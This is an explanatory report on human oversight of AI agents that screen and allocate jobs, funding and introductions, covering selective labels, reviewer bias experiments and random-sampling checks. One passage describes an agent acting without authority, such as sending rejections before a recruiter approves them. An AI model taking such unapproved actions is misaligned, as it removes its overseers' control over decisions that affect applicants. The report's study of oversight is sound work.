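# Human oversight of AI agents that allocate jobs, funding and introductions: detecting and correcting errors

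## What does an AI agent decide when it allocates opportunities, and what can a human overseer do?

Human oversight of AI allocation means watching, questioning and correcting AI systems that help hand out jobs, grants and introductions. Employers use them to find candidates, screen applications and hold first interviews. Funders use them to sort proposals, and networking platforms use them to choose who meets whom.

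Unlike many other things AI systems do, an allocation decision gives a scarce opportunity to some people and not to others. A correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing from the next, but a job given to one applicant is no longer available to the rest. A mistake that denies one person a place therefore usually gives that place to somebody else.

The scarce resource an agent allocates may be recruiters' time rather than the job itself. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) treats screening as a way for organisations to allocate "scarce evaluation capacity", which in practice means the hours recruiters have for reading applications and interviewing. An applicant can lose out at this stage, long before anyone compares her with the person who gets the job.

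### One hiring round

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), an interview study of 22 recruiters in the United States, divides recruitment into job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offering. It reports AI products for every stage except the final offer.

Before anyone applies, some recruiters now use a language model to turn a transcript of their conversation with the hiring manager about the job into a job description, interview questions and a rubric for marking the answers. Surati and colleagues call AI in this role an "invisible architect", because the rubric shapes every later judgement while the recruiters still regard the decisions as their own.

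The next step is sourcing, in which the employer advertises the job or a recruiter looks for candidates. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, on general sale since September 2025, turns job descriptions and a recruiter's notes into a list of qualifications, matches them to member profiles and helps write the messages, according to the trade newsletter ERE Weekly. People the search misses never learn about the job.

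At screening, a recruiter or a system compares each application with the requirements. *Better Together* (2025) describes a conventional process in which recruiters read the application beside a keyword-based match score and follow no fixed rule. The length of their shortlist depends on how many interview slots the next stage has, so the same application can pass one month and fail another without anyone having misjudged it.

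A person, a machine or both may interview applicants. *Better Together* describes an AI interview that takes place before a recruiter looks at the application. The recruiter may then read the AI's report. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes other products that give applicants game-like tests, predict personality, or analyse the words, faces and voices in recorded video. Somebody then ranks the remaining applicants, although software may have been ranking them since the search began. The employer makes offers from the top of the list and moves down when a candidate declines.

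Companies vary this sequence. The eight US technology firms in the data for *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) typically screened applicants once, held a first interview and then further interviews, and made an offer. A grant round has similar steps: a call for proposals, an eligibility check, expert review, a ranking and an award. An introduction service has fewer steps. The platform searches, ranks and puts two people in touch, and the scarce resource is their time and attention.

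A candidate lost at an early stage stays out unless someone goes back to look for them. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 works on recruitment AI, point out that even a perfect ranking cannot recover a qualified candidate whom the search never returned. Suppose that sourcing, screening and interviewing each lose one in ten of the suitable people who reach that stage. Only about 73 of every 100 then reach the ranking, and a check on the ranking alone will miss the other 27.

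### From a scoring tool to an agent

At any of these stages, an AI system may do quite different kinds of work. It can score an applicant 62 out of 100, or recommend that the recruiter not interview her. It can gather information, for instance by asking for a missing certificate or questioning her in a call. It can also act by sending the rejection. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, because permission for one does not imply permission for the next.

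An AI agent carries out a task in several steps and takes actions itself, whereas a scoring tool only produces a score or recommendation. Zhao and Wei's definition is stricter about how the agent works. It requires a recruiting agent to keep track of the case, observe the world through tools such as search, and adapt its next step to what it finds. They reserve the term "action-capable" for an agent that can also change an outside system or start a consequential communication. HR Brew (2025) reported that LinkedIn's agent can handle some basic screening questions after hours, while the recruiter is away, which goes beyond producing a score.

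A system's abilities are separate from the permissions its users give it. Zhao and Wei grade permission in four levels: observe, recommend, prepare an action for approval, and execute the action. They record authority over the hiring decision separately, because an agent may conduct a whole interview on its own while a person still decides whom to hire. None of the 40 works they coded shows that a system can safely hold authority over that decision.

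A system that only makes recommendations can still, in effect, make decisions. If a filter puts 100 applications in front of a recruiter and she never opens the other 900, the filter has in effect decided those 900 cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the system's user should presume that the process is automated and oversee it accordingly.

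### Who is involved, and where the human stands

The provider builds or sells the system, and the deployer is the employer, funder or platform that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives similar definitions from the EU's AI Act: a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. One company can be both, but the law gives each role different duties.

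An overseer is a person who monitors the system as part of their job and can question, change or stop its decisions. The affected person is the applicant, the researcher seeking funding, or the member hoping for an introduction. The affected person usually sees the least of the process but often knows their own record best.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as deliberate human activity meant to reduce risk, in which people monitor a system and intervene when needed. Because it is deliberate, someone has to assign the job, train the person and allow time for it. Besides catching mistakes, oversight should make the selection more accurate and keep it fair between groups and individuals. It should also treat applicants as people who can give reasons and ask for them, and ensure that someone is accountable for the result. These aims can conflict.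 For example, giving every borderline candidate a second interview may improve accuracy but still be unfair to those who fell just below the borderline range.

Writers on the subject usually describe three positions for the human. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal explainer, takes them from the EU's Ethics Guidelines:

- A human *in the loop* takes an active part in the process, which in hiring usually means approving each decision before it takes effect. With 1,000 applications and three minutes for each, that comes to 50 hours of reading.
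- A human *on the loop* lets the system run, monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong. This costs less time, but some decisions will already have taken effect.
- A human *in command* decides when and how to use the system at all, sets its aims and reviews totals, such as how many people from each group reached an interview.

Which errors overseers can see depends on what they review. A recruiter who approves individual cases may notice a garbled transcript but is unlikely to see that garbled transcripts cluster among speakers of one language. Someone who reviews totals may see the cluster without knowing whose transcript to fix. Large deployers therefore have reason to combine these types of oversight. Reviewing a sample of cases is a common compromise, but the EDPS notes that this review comes after the decision and that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed.

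Gaube and colleagues describe an example in which an AI system transcribes recorded video interviews and gives each applicant a fit score from 0 to 100 percent. A hiring manager monitors individual cases, with a tool that warns of bad audio, and can ignore the score and assess the applicant herself. A technician monitors the figures over time and can switch the scoring off. A compliance officer judges whether reported problems amount to unfairness and can also stop the system. By writing down these roles, they found that it could become unclear which of two overseers was responsible when both had a formal duty.

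An overseer's basic power is to override the system by making a decision that differs from what it recommended or did. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) adds the power to suspend the system, and calls for "stop-the-line" authority, so that an overseer who suspects a general fault can halt everything without fear of reprisal. Without such powers, an overseer can do little to correct errors. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students got lower results than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

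An overseer cannot make up for a bad system. The EDPS checklist treats the need for frequent intervention to avoid harm as a sign of faulty design, and advises against putting such a system into use until the deployer has dealt with the risks.

### Five sources of error

"The system got it wrong" can mean at least five things, and they call for different repairs.

The system may have wrong data about a person. For example, software may misread a scanned date, or find no entry for the right to work and treat the blank as a "no". Zhao and Wei want such fields to stay "unknown" until there is evidence either way. In the video-interview example from Gaube and colleagues, poor sound corrupts the transcript, especially when the applicant's first language is not English. The applicant's score then falls, even though the software may be scoring the transcript as intended.

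In a wrong prediction, by contrast, the facts are right but the estimate of how well the person would do is wrong. Some wrong predictions are unavoidable, because nobody can foresee an employee's next three years from a file and a conversation, so one bad hire is weak evidence of a bad system.

A system with a wrong criterion accurately measures something the job does not require. Zhao and Wei imagine a search for a senior engineer in which experience with multilingual systems is only a preference and the location is still undecided. If the software turns either into a strict requirement without telling anyone, it excludes people the employer would have been glad to meet. Testing the system against its own criterion will not reveal this error, because the system may apply that criterion perfectly. An AI-drafted rubric can introduce the error before any applications arrive.

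An agent can also make a sound judgement and then fail to carry it out. A file may get lost between two databases, an invitation may go to an old address, or an AI interviewer's call may drop and the system may log the applicant as a no-show. These are ordinary office errors, but they become more common when an agent does the sending, calling and filing that a scoring tool leaves to people.

Finally, an agent may make a decision without authority, for example by sending rejections before the recruiter has approved the list. This is an error even if every rejection is justified. Under Zhao and Wei's proposed safeguard for outreach, the agent may draft a message but cannot send it until an authorised reviewer has seen the pool of candidates, the filters, the evidence and the uncertainty.

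One case may involve several of these errors, but telling them apart helps the overseer decide how to respond. A wrong record needs correcting, and the applicant can usually help. The overseer can refer a poor predictor to the provider and a bad criterion to the hiring manager. A failed call needs to be retried, and if the agent took an unauthorised action, its permissions need tightening.

### Scarcity and error in a round of 1,000 applicants

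An example shows how to count the damage. 1,000 people apply for 100 places, and 200 of them are suitable, meaning they meet the job's criteria. The system gives 70 places to suitable applicants and 30 to unsuitable ones.

The 30 places are misallocated because each went to someone who does not meet the criteria while a suitable person got nothing. Although 200 − 70 = 130 suitable people were turned away, only 30 of those rejections result from errors, because a perfect system would fill all 100 places with suitable people and still turn away the other 100.

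In general, let *S* be the number of suitable applicants, *K* the number of places and *h* the number of suitable people chosen. If there are at least as many suitable people as places, and every place is filled, then

suitable people turned away = *S* − *h* = (*S* − *K*) + (*K* − *h*).

The first bracket is scarcity, here 100. The second is error, here 30, and it equals the number of misallocated places. A random draw gives a useful comparison:

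| | Random draw (average) | The system | Perfect selection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suitable people given places | 20 | 70 | 100 |
| Misallocated places | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Suitable people turned away | 180 | 130 | 100 |
| Part due to scarcity | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Part due to error | 80 | 30 | 0 |

Confusing scarcity with error leads to bad conclusions. If the employer halves the places to 50 and selects perfectly, the number of suitable people turned away rises to 150, although the system no longer makes any mistakes. If it instead adds 30 places and gives them all to suitable people, the number falls from 130 to 100, as if the errors had been corrected, but the original 30 places are still misallocated. An overseer normally can't add places to reduce scarcity and can only reduce error by improving decisions.

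Common performance measures have the same problem. The system finds 70 of the 200 suitable people, or 35 percent, which makes it look worse than it is because no system could find more than 50 percent with 100 places. Overall accuracy overstates its performance. If turning away a suitable person counts as an error, the system is right about 840 of the 1,000 applicants, or 84 percent, but rejecting everyone would score 80 percent.

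An overseer cannot tell from the totals which 30 of the 130 lost a place through error. All 130 met the criteria, and the criteria alone do not rank them. If the employer took back the 30 misallocated places and drew lots among the 130, each would have about a 23 percent chance of getting one. So an applicant who shows that she was suitable has shown that she could have had a place, but not that one should have gone to her.

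The overseer in the example also has knowledge that no real overseer has. Suitability is a yes or no, the criterion is the right one, and somebody knows who the 200 suitable people are. An actual employer sees how people perform only if it hires them, a problem statisticians call selective labels. It may therefore eventually discover the 30 unsuitable people on its payroll without identifying the 130 suitable people it did not hire.

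## Why is it hard to see who was wrongly turned away?

After the round of 1,000 applicants, the employer's records eventually show 70 successful hires, 30 failed ones and no outcome for the 900 people rejected. The employer cannot even tell from these records whether the 30 bad hires were avoidable, because the records would be the same whether 70 or 200 of the applicants were suitable. If 70 were suitable, the system found all of them and nobody better was available for the other 30 places. If 200 were, all 30 places should have gone to suitable people who were rejected.

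This problem is called selective labels. In machine learning, a label is the known outcome attached to a record, and here the selection itself determines which records get one. Lenders have the same problem. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications to the US online lender LendingClub from 2012. The company issued 53,367 loans, and nobody knows whether the other 337,277 applicants would have repaid. Applicants with a recorded credit score below 660 made up 46 percent of applications, and LendingClub lent to none of them, so there are no similar borrowers to compare them with.

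Statisticians have tried to infer how rejected people would have fared from the outcomes of accepted ones, a technique lenders call reject inference. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reexamines a German bank's 9,780 credit applications, of which the bank accepted 4,000, and concludes that the data lack the information needed to correct for the missing outcomes.

### How retraining preserves a mistake

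Suppose the system underrates applicants who have taken a career break and rejects nearly all of them. When the provider retrains it on the performance of the people hired, the new data include too few people with career breaks to correct the low estimate, so the system makes the same mistake in the next round.

Errors in favour of applicants tend to correct themselves. If the system overrates graduates of one university, the employer hires them, sees them struggle, and the retrained system gives later graduates lower ratings. The success rate among recruits may therefore improve year after year while people with career breaks are still rejected. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes this feedback loop and notes that it disappears if people's outcomes enter the training data whether or not they were selected.

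An agent that revises its own procedures could go through the loop faster. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) studies such an agent in credit work. Analysts review every case it flags but only 5 percent of the cases it clears, so the improvements proposed for it address false alarms and hardly ever misses. In hiring, the rejections are the cases that nobody reviews.

Ordinary performance tests can hide the damage because they also use data from the people who were accepted. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, simulated a lender that kept retraining its model on its own borrowers. When the model was tested on past borrowers, about 1.4 percent of the loans it approved appeared to be bad, compared with about 21 percent when it was tested on a representative set of applicants. Scarone (2026), in *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the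 ML Data Lifecycle*, found that standard measures can give better scores to strategies that make selection bias worse.

### Interviewing a random sample of the rejected

The employer can estimate how many suitable applicants it turned away by interviewing 90 of the 900 rejected applicants, chosen at random. Since 130 of the 900 are suitable, about 13 of the 90 should be. The employer doesn't know the total is 130, but if it finds 13 suitable applicants in the sample, or 14.4 percent, it can estimate that the same share of all 900, about 130, are suitable.

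Another draw might easily have produced 9 suitable people, or 18. If *p* is the share found suitable and *n* the number interviewed, the approximate 95 percent interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 14.4% ± 7.3 percentage points.

So between 7 and 22 percent of the rejected applicants, or roughly 65 to 195 people, were probably suitable. By the same formula, halving the margin of error would take four times as many interviews, or 360.

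The estimate is imprecise, but even at its low end, 65 suitable people were available for the 30 places that went to unsuitable ones. The employer can therefore conclude that all 30 places were misallocated, which it could not have learned from its hiring records alone.

At an hour each, the interviews take 90 hours, or about seven hours for every suitable person found. They also have to be accurate, because when most of a group is unsuitable, a small error rate produces a large error in the estimate. If the interviewers recognise all 13 suitable people but wrongly pass one in ten of the other 77, about 21 people will pass and the employer will estimate that it turned away 207 suitable applicants instead of 130.

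The sample must also be random. People who complain, or whom a recruiter happens to remember, may differ from the rest, so the employer cannot generalize from them to everyone it rejected. It could save money by sampling only those who narrowly missed the cut-off. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) similarly proposes that lenders approve some applicants below the usual threshold, but none below a second, lower limit. This keeps losses down, but the lender learns nothing about anyone below the lower limit. If the system uses a wrong criterion, some of the best people may be below that limit.

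Monedo, a financial technology company making small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have refused. Kozodoi and colleagues report that 66 percent of these borrowers fell at least three months behind, against 39 percent of those accepted in the usual way. That is about 530 more bad loans than the same number of normally selected borrowers would have produced. But the sample also shows that Monedo had been refusing people who would have repaid. At its historical acceptance rate of 20 to 40 percent, the figures imply that between 16 and 27 percent of the applicants it refused were good borrowers.

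Other lenders besides Monedo have tried this. Andrews, writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, quotes the finance researcher Laura Blattner as saying that some financial technology companies already give loans to learn who repays.

It is less certain how many rejected applicants a lender needs to approve. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found on three real datasets that approving 2 to 5 percent of them was enough to diagnose how severe the feedback loop was, at almost no cost. Judged by accuracy alone, the lender should have approved none of them, but approving some improved the quality of its rejections. Such low rates suit a lender with many thousands of applicants. In the hiring example, 2 percent of the rejected applicants is 18 people, of whom two or three would be suitable, and an employer could not conclude much from so few.

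### Choosing people in order to learn about them

A random sample measures how many suitable people the system misses. The selection process can also include exploration, by giving some places to people the system is uncertain about. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested this approach on past hiring data in *Hiring as Exploration*.

Li and colleagues studied 88,666 applications for jobs in business and data analysis at a large US company between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants on the résumé alone, and about one interview in ten led to a hire. The researchers trained two models on the applications from before 2018 and used the later ones to compare the models' choices with the recruiters'.

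The first was a conventional supervised model, which learns from past examples with known outcomes. It estimated the chance that an applicant, if interviewed, would receive and accept an offer, and selected those with the highest estimates. After every 100 applicants, the researchers retrained it on the new outcomes.

The second followed an upper-confidence-bound rule, which adds a bonus for uncertainty:

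score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty.

The bonus is larger for applicants whose recorded characteristics differ more from those in the training data, especially characteristics that vary little in the data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 30 percent and an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 25 percent and 10 points. The supervised model ranks the first higher. The upper-confidence-bound rule scores the first at about 34 and the second at about 45, so the second gets the interview. Her result is then added to the data, and the bonus for people like her shrinks.

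| | Recruiters | Supervised model | Exploration model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of those selected who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The exploration model had no rule favouring Black or Hispanic applicants. These applicants gained because the model rated people on how good they might turn out to be, and because Black and Hispanic applicants were less common in its training data. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the model, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14 percent, still above the recruiters' figure.

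Many of the people the models chose never had an interview, so for the last row of the table, the researchers used three methods to estimate what would have happened to them.

The researchers began with the applicants whom recruiters had interviewed, whose outcomes are known. People with high scores from either model were more likely to be hired. The recruiters' preferences, reconstructed from their past choices, had almost no relation to who was hired. But this comparison leaves out everyone the recruiters rejected, and the recruiters may have been good at recognizing applicants who had no chance of being hired.

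To account for the rejected applicants, Li and colleagues then gave more weight to interviewed people from groups that recruiters seldom chose. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants with a certain background, each person interviewed counts as 20. This weighting produced the 32 and 27 percent in the table. The method works only if recruiters had no useful information about applicants beyond what is in the data. That is plausible here because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw mostly standardised fields.

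The third method tested that assumption by using the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were much more lenient than others. If recruiters could see hidden promise, the few people chosen by strict recruiters should have done better than the many chosen by lenient ones, but they did not. Among borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned to a lenient recruiter, those with high model scores were again more likely to be hired.

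Three different methods gave fairly strong evidence that this company's recruiters were overlooking good applicants. The evidence that exploration works better than ordinary prediction is weaker. The exploration model's estimated hiring rate was 5 percentage points below the supervised model's. Its advantage is supposed to come later, from what it learns, but the researchers saw no sign of either model learning during the 16-month test. The exploration model detected a change sooner only when they simulated one, with one group's applicants steadily improving.

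The study also relied on old records, so neither model chose anybody in reality, and each could learn only from those of its picks whom the recruiters had interviewed. If the exploration model selected 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed five, it would learn from just those five. The study covers one company and one kind of work. Being hired also does not show that someone would perform well, because it depends on the judgement of the managers who make the offers. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 people in the training data. These gave no sign that the recruiters were accepting lower hiring rates in exchange for better performance, but they are too few to rule it out.

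A live trial would resolve several of these doubts. Li and colleagues reviewed industry surveys and found no report of a company hiring this way.

The upper-confidence-bound rule picks unusual applicants with good prospects, so the employer cannot assume that rejected applicants as a whole would succeed at the same rate. To estimate how many suitable people it is turning away, the employer still needs a random sample of the applicants it rejects.

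### When past bias reverses

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show mathematically that a system trained on the decisions of biased recruiters can be biased in the opposite direction.

A manager might hire white applicants if she expects them to score at least 60 out of 100 at work, but Black applicants only if she expects at least 70. She relies partly on impressions that nobody records. Among recruits with similar résumés, the Black recruits will then perform better on average, because they had to make a better impression to be hired. A model trained on the recruits' résumés, race and performance will therefore predict higher performance for Black applicants in general, and the more biased the manager was, the more it will favour them.

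The manager's bias can reverse if the provider trains the system to predict how recruits perform, using only the records of recruits. But the system inherits her bias if the provider trains it to predict whom she would choose, or keeps rejected applicants in the data and records them all as failures. Li and colleagues describe these last two approaches as common in screening and avoided them for this reason.

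*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) discusses medical models that treat untested patients as healthy, much as other models treat rejected applicants as failures. Doctors test women too rarely for heart disease, so a model trained on such records may recommend testing fewer women. Such labels can make a model inaccurate as well as unfair. When Kozodoi and colleagues compared ten ways of training Monedo's credit model, labelling every rejected applicant a bad borrower performed worst, well behind leaving rejected applicants out.

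The reversal is not a reliable way to repair past discrimination. The proof assumes that a manager simply sets a higher bar for one group, that she also selects on useful information missing from the data, and that the company measures performance without bias. If supervisors underrate Black employees, the last assumption fails. The second apparently failed at the company that Li and colleagues studied, where recruiters showed no sign of using hidden information and the supervised model selected fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had. Rambachan and Roth illustrated their result with police searches in New York, artificially varying the amount of bias in the records, rather than with a working hiring system. Still, their result gives an overseer reason to ask the provider what outcome it trained the system to predict and what it did with the people who were rejected.

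### Drawing lots near the cut-off

Uncertainty is a reason to explore, since exploring gathers information. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that it is also a reason to make the allocation partly random.

Part of the argument comes from the philosopher John Broome, who holds that fairness can give a person some claim to a good even when someone else's claim is slightly stronger. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and their chances of survival are 51 and 49 percent. Always choosing the first patient gives the second nothing, although her claim is almost as strong. A lottery weighted by the strength of their claims would give her a chance.

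Many employers buy screening software from the same provider, so the same mistake can be repeated across employers. If the software underrates someone, she may be turned down for every job she applies for, whereas independent human recruiters would probably have made different mistakes. Adding some randomness to the decisions makes it less likely that the same person is rejected everywhere.

The obvious objection to a lottery is that it is unfair to the best candidate, because bad luck could deny her a job she has earned. Jain and colleagues discuss a version of this objection from the philosopher Brad Hooker. If one patient has a 99 percent chance of survival and another has a 1 percent chance, letting the second win a lottery would be a serious injustice to the first.

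Jain and colleagues propose a partial lottery. In the hiring example, the 50 applicants with the highest scores would receive places outright. The next 100, ranked 51st to 150th, would enter a draw for the remaining 50 places, with better odds for higher scores. Anyone ranked lower would have no chance. In simulations, selecting this way lowered the expected success rate by less than 5 percentage points. Jain and colleagues also tested the method on Swiss unemployment records. The share of help that went to people who would otherwise have been out of work for at least a year fell by only 0.8 percent.

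This does not fully answer the objection, since the person ranked 60th may still lose to the person ranked 140th. Whether that wrongs her depends on how accurate the ranking is. The supervised model in *Hiring as Exploration* was far better than the recruiters, but when it compared an interviewee who was hired with one who was not, it ranked the hired one higher only 64 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. When predictions are that weak, a difference of 80 places near the middle of the list is little evidence of who deserves the job. If the employer has strong evidence that one candidate is better, such as a reliable work test, there is little reason to draw lots between them.

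Employers that want to try a lottery have good reason to start by using it to choose whom to interview. An applicant who loses that draw loses a chance at the job, which is a smaller loss than losing a draw for the job itself after proving in several interviews that she could do it. Because luck would decide who got in from the middle of the list, employers could also use the winners' results, adjusted for their different odds of winning, to estimate how many of the losers were suitable.

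## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

An employer worried about its 900 rejected applicants might ask someone to review the rejections. How much this helps depends on how well the reviewer can tell suitable applicants from unsuitable ones, and on how much evidence she wants before overturning a rejection. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, which treats these two factors separately.

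The theory uses a hit rate, which is the share of cases needing attention that the reviewer flags, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of other cases that she flags. Among the 900 rejected applicants, 130 are suitable and 770 are not. A reviewer with a hit rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent flags 78 suitable people and 77 unsuitable ones. Someone who flagged 10 percent of the rejections at random would flag 13 suitable people and 77 unsuitable ones, so the reviewer finds 65 more suitable people because of her skill.

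Her threshold is the amount of evidence she needs before flagging a case. If she lowers it, both rates go up. Her skill, called sensitivity, stays the same:

sensitivity = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Hers is 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53, and the random reviewer's is zero. With the same skill and other thresholds, she would produce these results:

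| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Suitable people flagged | Unsuitable people flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict threshold | 30% | 2% | 39 | 15 |
| Her usual threshold | 60% | 10% | 78 | 77 |
| Lenient threshold | 84% | 30% | 110 | 231 |
| Random reviewer | 10% | 10% | 13 | 77 |

The random reviewer overturns more rejections (90) than the skilled reviewer with a strict threshold (54), so the number of overrides is a poor measure of a review's quality.

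The 78 suitable people the reviewer found among the rejected can't be hired yet, because all 100 places are taken. She also can't tell from the rejections which 30 places went to unsuitable people, so she has to check the 100 selected applicants too, before the offers go out. Suppose she is equally good at this, and removes 18 of the 30 unsuitable people and, by mistake, 7 of the 70 suitable ones. If the employer fills the 25 free places by lot from the 155 people she flagged among the rejected, about 13 of the replacements will be suitable. The number of suitable people with places then rises from 70 to about 76. If the random reviewer did both checks, it would fall to about 64.

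Employers seldom know how often a reviewer catches the system's mistakes, because they don't know which candidates were suitable. Researchers get around this by inventing the candidates, the system's advice or both.

### Equal candidates and biased advice

For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 575 people in the United States through an online research platform and had them screen résumés for 16 occupations. They obtained usable data from 528 people. Half the occupations were high-status, such as construction manager, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper.

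In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). These four were about equally qualified, according to ratings the researchers collected beforehand. The fifth was plainly unqualified and served as an attention check. Participants who left out the fifth candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, which showed which group they favoured.

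The AI's recommendations were simulated. A neutral AI recommended one candidate from each group. A severely biased one recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of real language models, and also reversed it to favour the other group. For high-status jobs, the results were:

| AI advice | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often people did |
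|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

The widely quoted figure of 90 percent agreement comes from cases where a severely biased AI recommended candidates for high-status jobs. For low-status jobs, the figure was about 85 percent. Wilson and colleagues found no significant racial preference when participants had no AI advice or neutral advice. Participants who thought the advice was poor still followed it to a large extent. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than they were without advice.

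Some participants took an implicit association test before screening candidates. This test uses reaction times to measure how strongly a person links racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use similar tests in bias training. Participants who took it first selected candidates who did not fit the stereotype about 13 percent more often, but this is only a trend because none of the individual comparisons behind it was statistically significant.

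The four candidates were equally good, so more checking would not have revealed a better one, even though the results look like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Each participant also saw only one round of severely biased advice, which is not enough to notice a pattern. The experiment shows how easily people follow advice in a close decision, but it does not show whether they would accept a clearly worse candidate. Close decisions are still common near a cut-off, and a biased system can tilt them all in the same direction without any one of them looking wrong.

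### Professionals who seldom followed the advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found much less agreement among professionals. The applicants in the study were members of the public in Italy and Germany, who had added up as many sums as they could in five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back.

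The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. About a third worked alone, another third saw grades from a "generic" AI trained on all six characteristics, and the rest saw grades from a "fair" AI trained without gender and nationality. The researchers told the last two groups which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

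Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one and did not rate it as fairer. Those who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to follow it than the others.

Without AI, the professionals chose no better than chance, and having the AI did not help. Applicants chosen by the human resources group averaged about 60 correct sums. Following the generic AI would have raised the average to 65, and following the fair AI to 61, although these two figures may be too high because the researchers did not test the AI on separate data.

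EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), an early summary, reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", but the final report shows that the advice still changed who was chosen. A small, consistent influence over thousands of choices can change a group's chances even if most individual choices stay the same.

The effects on gender bias differed from those on nationality bias. Working alone, the professionals tended to favour women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair AI. The generic AI favoured men and moved the professionals' choices towards them. The final report's summary says that the generic AI introduced a bias against women, but its results chapter says that the overall bias against men shrank and that a bias against women appeared among male professionals.

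The generic AI favoured Germans and made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. This effect was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when working alone. The fair AI ignored nationality, which removed this influence, but German professionals who used it were still biased against Italians.

A conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. Several differences might explain the contrast with Wilson and colleagues' participants, who received a flat fee and chose between equally qualified applicants. The professionals had a financial reason to choose well, saw real differences between applicants, and had stated their preferences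 before they began. Neither experiment varied these conditions, so it is hard to say which mattered.

In both experiments, the AI's bias affected the final choices, whether reviewers agreed with the AI 90 percent of the time or 55 percent. The professionals rejected nearly half of the AI's strongest recommendations, but this did not improve their choices. An employer therefore cannot treat frequent overrides as proof that its reviewers are catching errors.

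### Why a better AI can make people less careful

In an earlier experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua asked whether people pay less attention when the AI is better. His explanation starts from the effort that reviewing takes. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a reviewer and the effort of reading the file subtracts 0.2. If reading always reveals the right answer, it is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 to her.

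If the AI makes a reviewer 75 percent sure about a candidate, reading the file is still worth the effort, so she reads it and gets the decision right. If a better AI makes her 85 percent sure, she relies on it without reading the file and is wrong 15 percent of the time. Improving the AI has therefore made the decisions worse. They improve again when the AI is nearly perfect, because it makes few errors for her to miss.

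To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each for a software engineering post. He asked them to judge only the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75 percent, about 85 percent or 100 percent of the time, and they knew how accurate it was. Every recruiter could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

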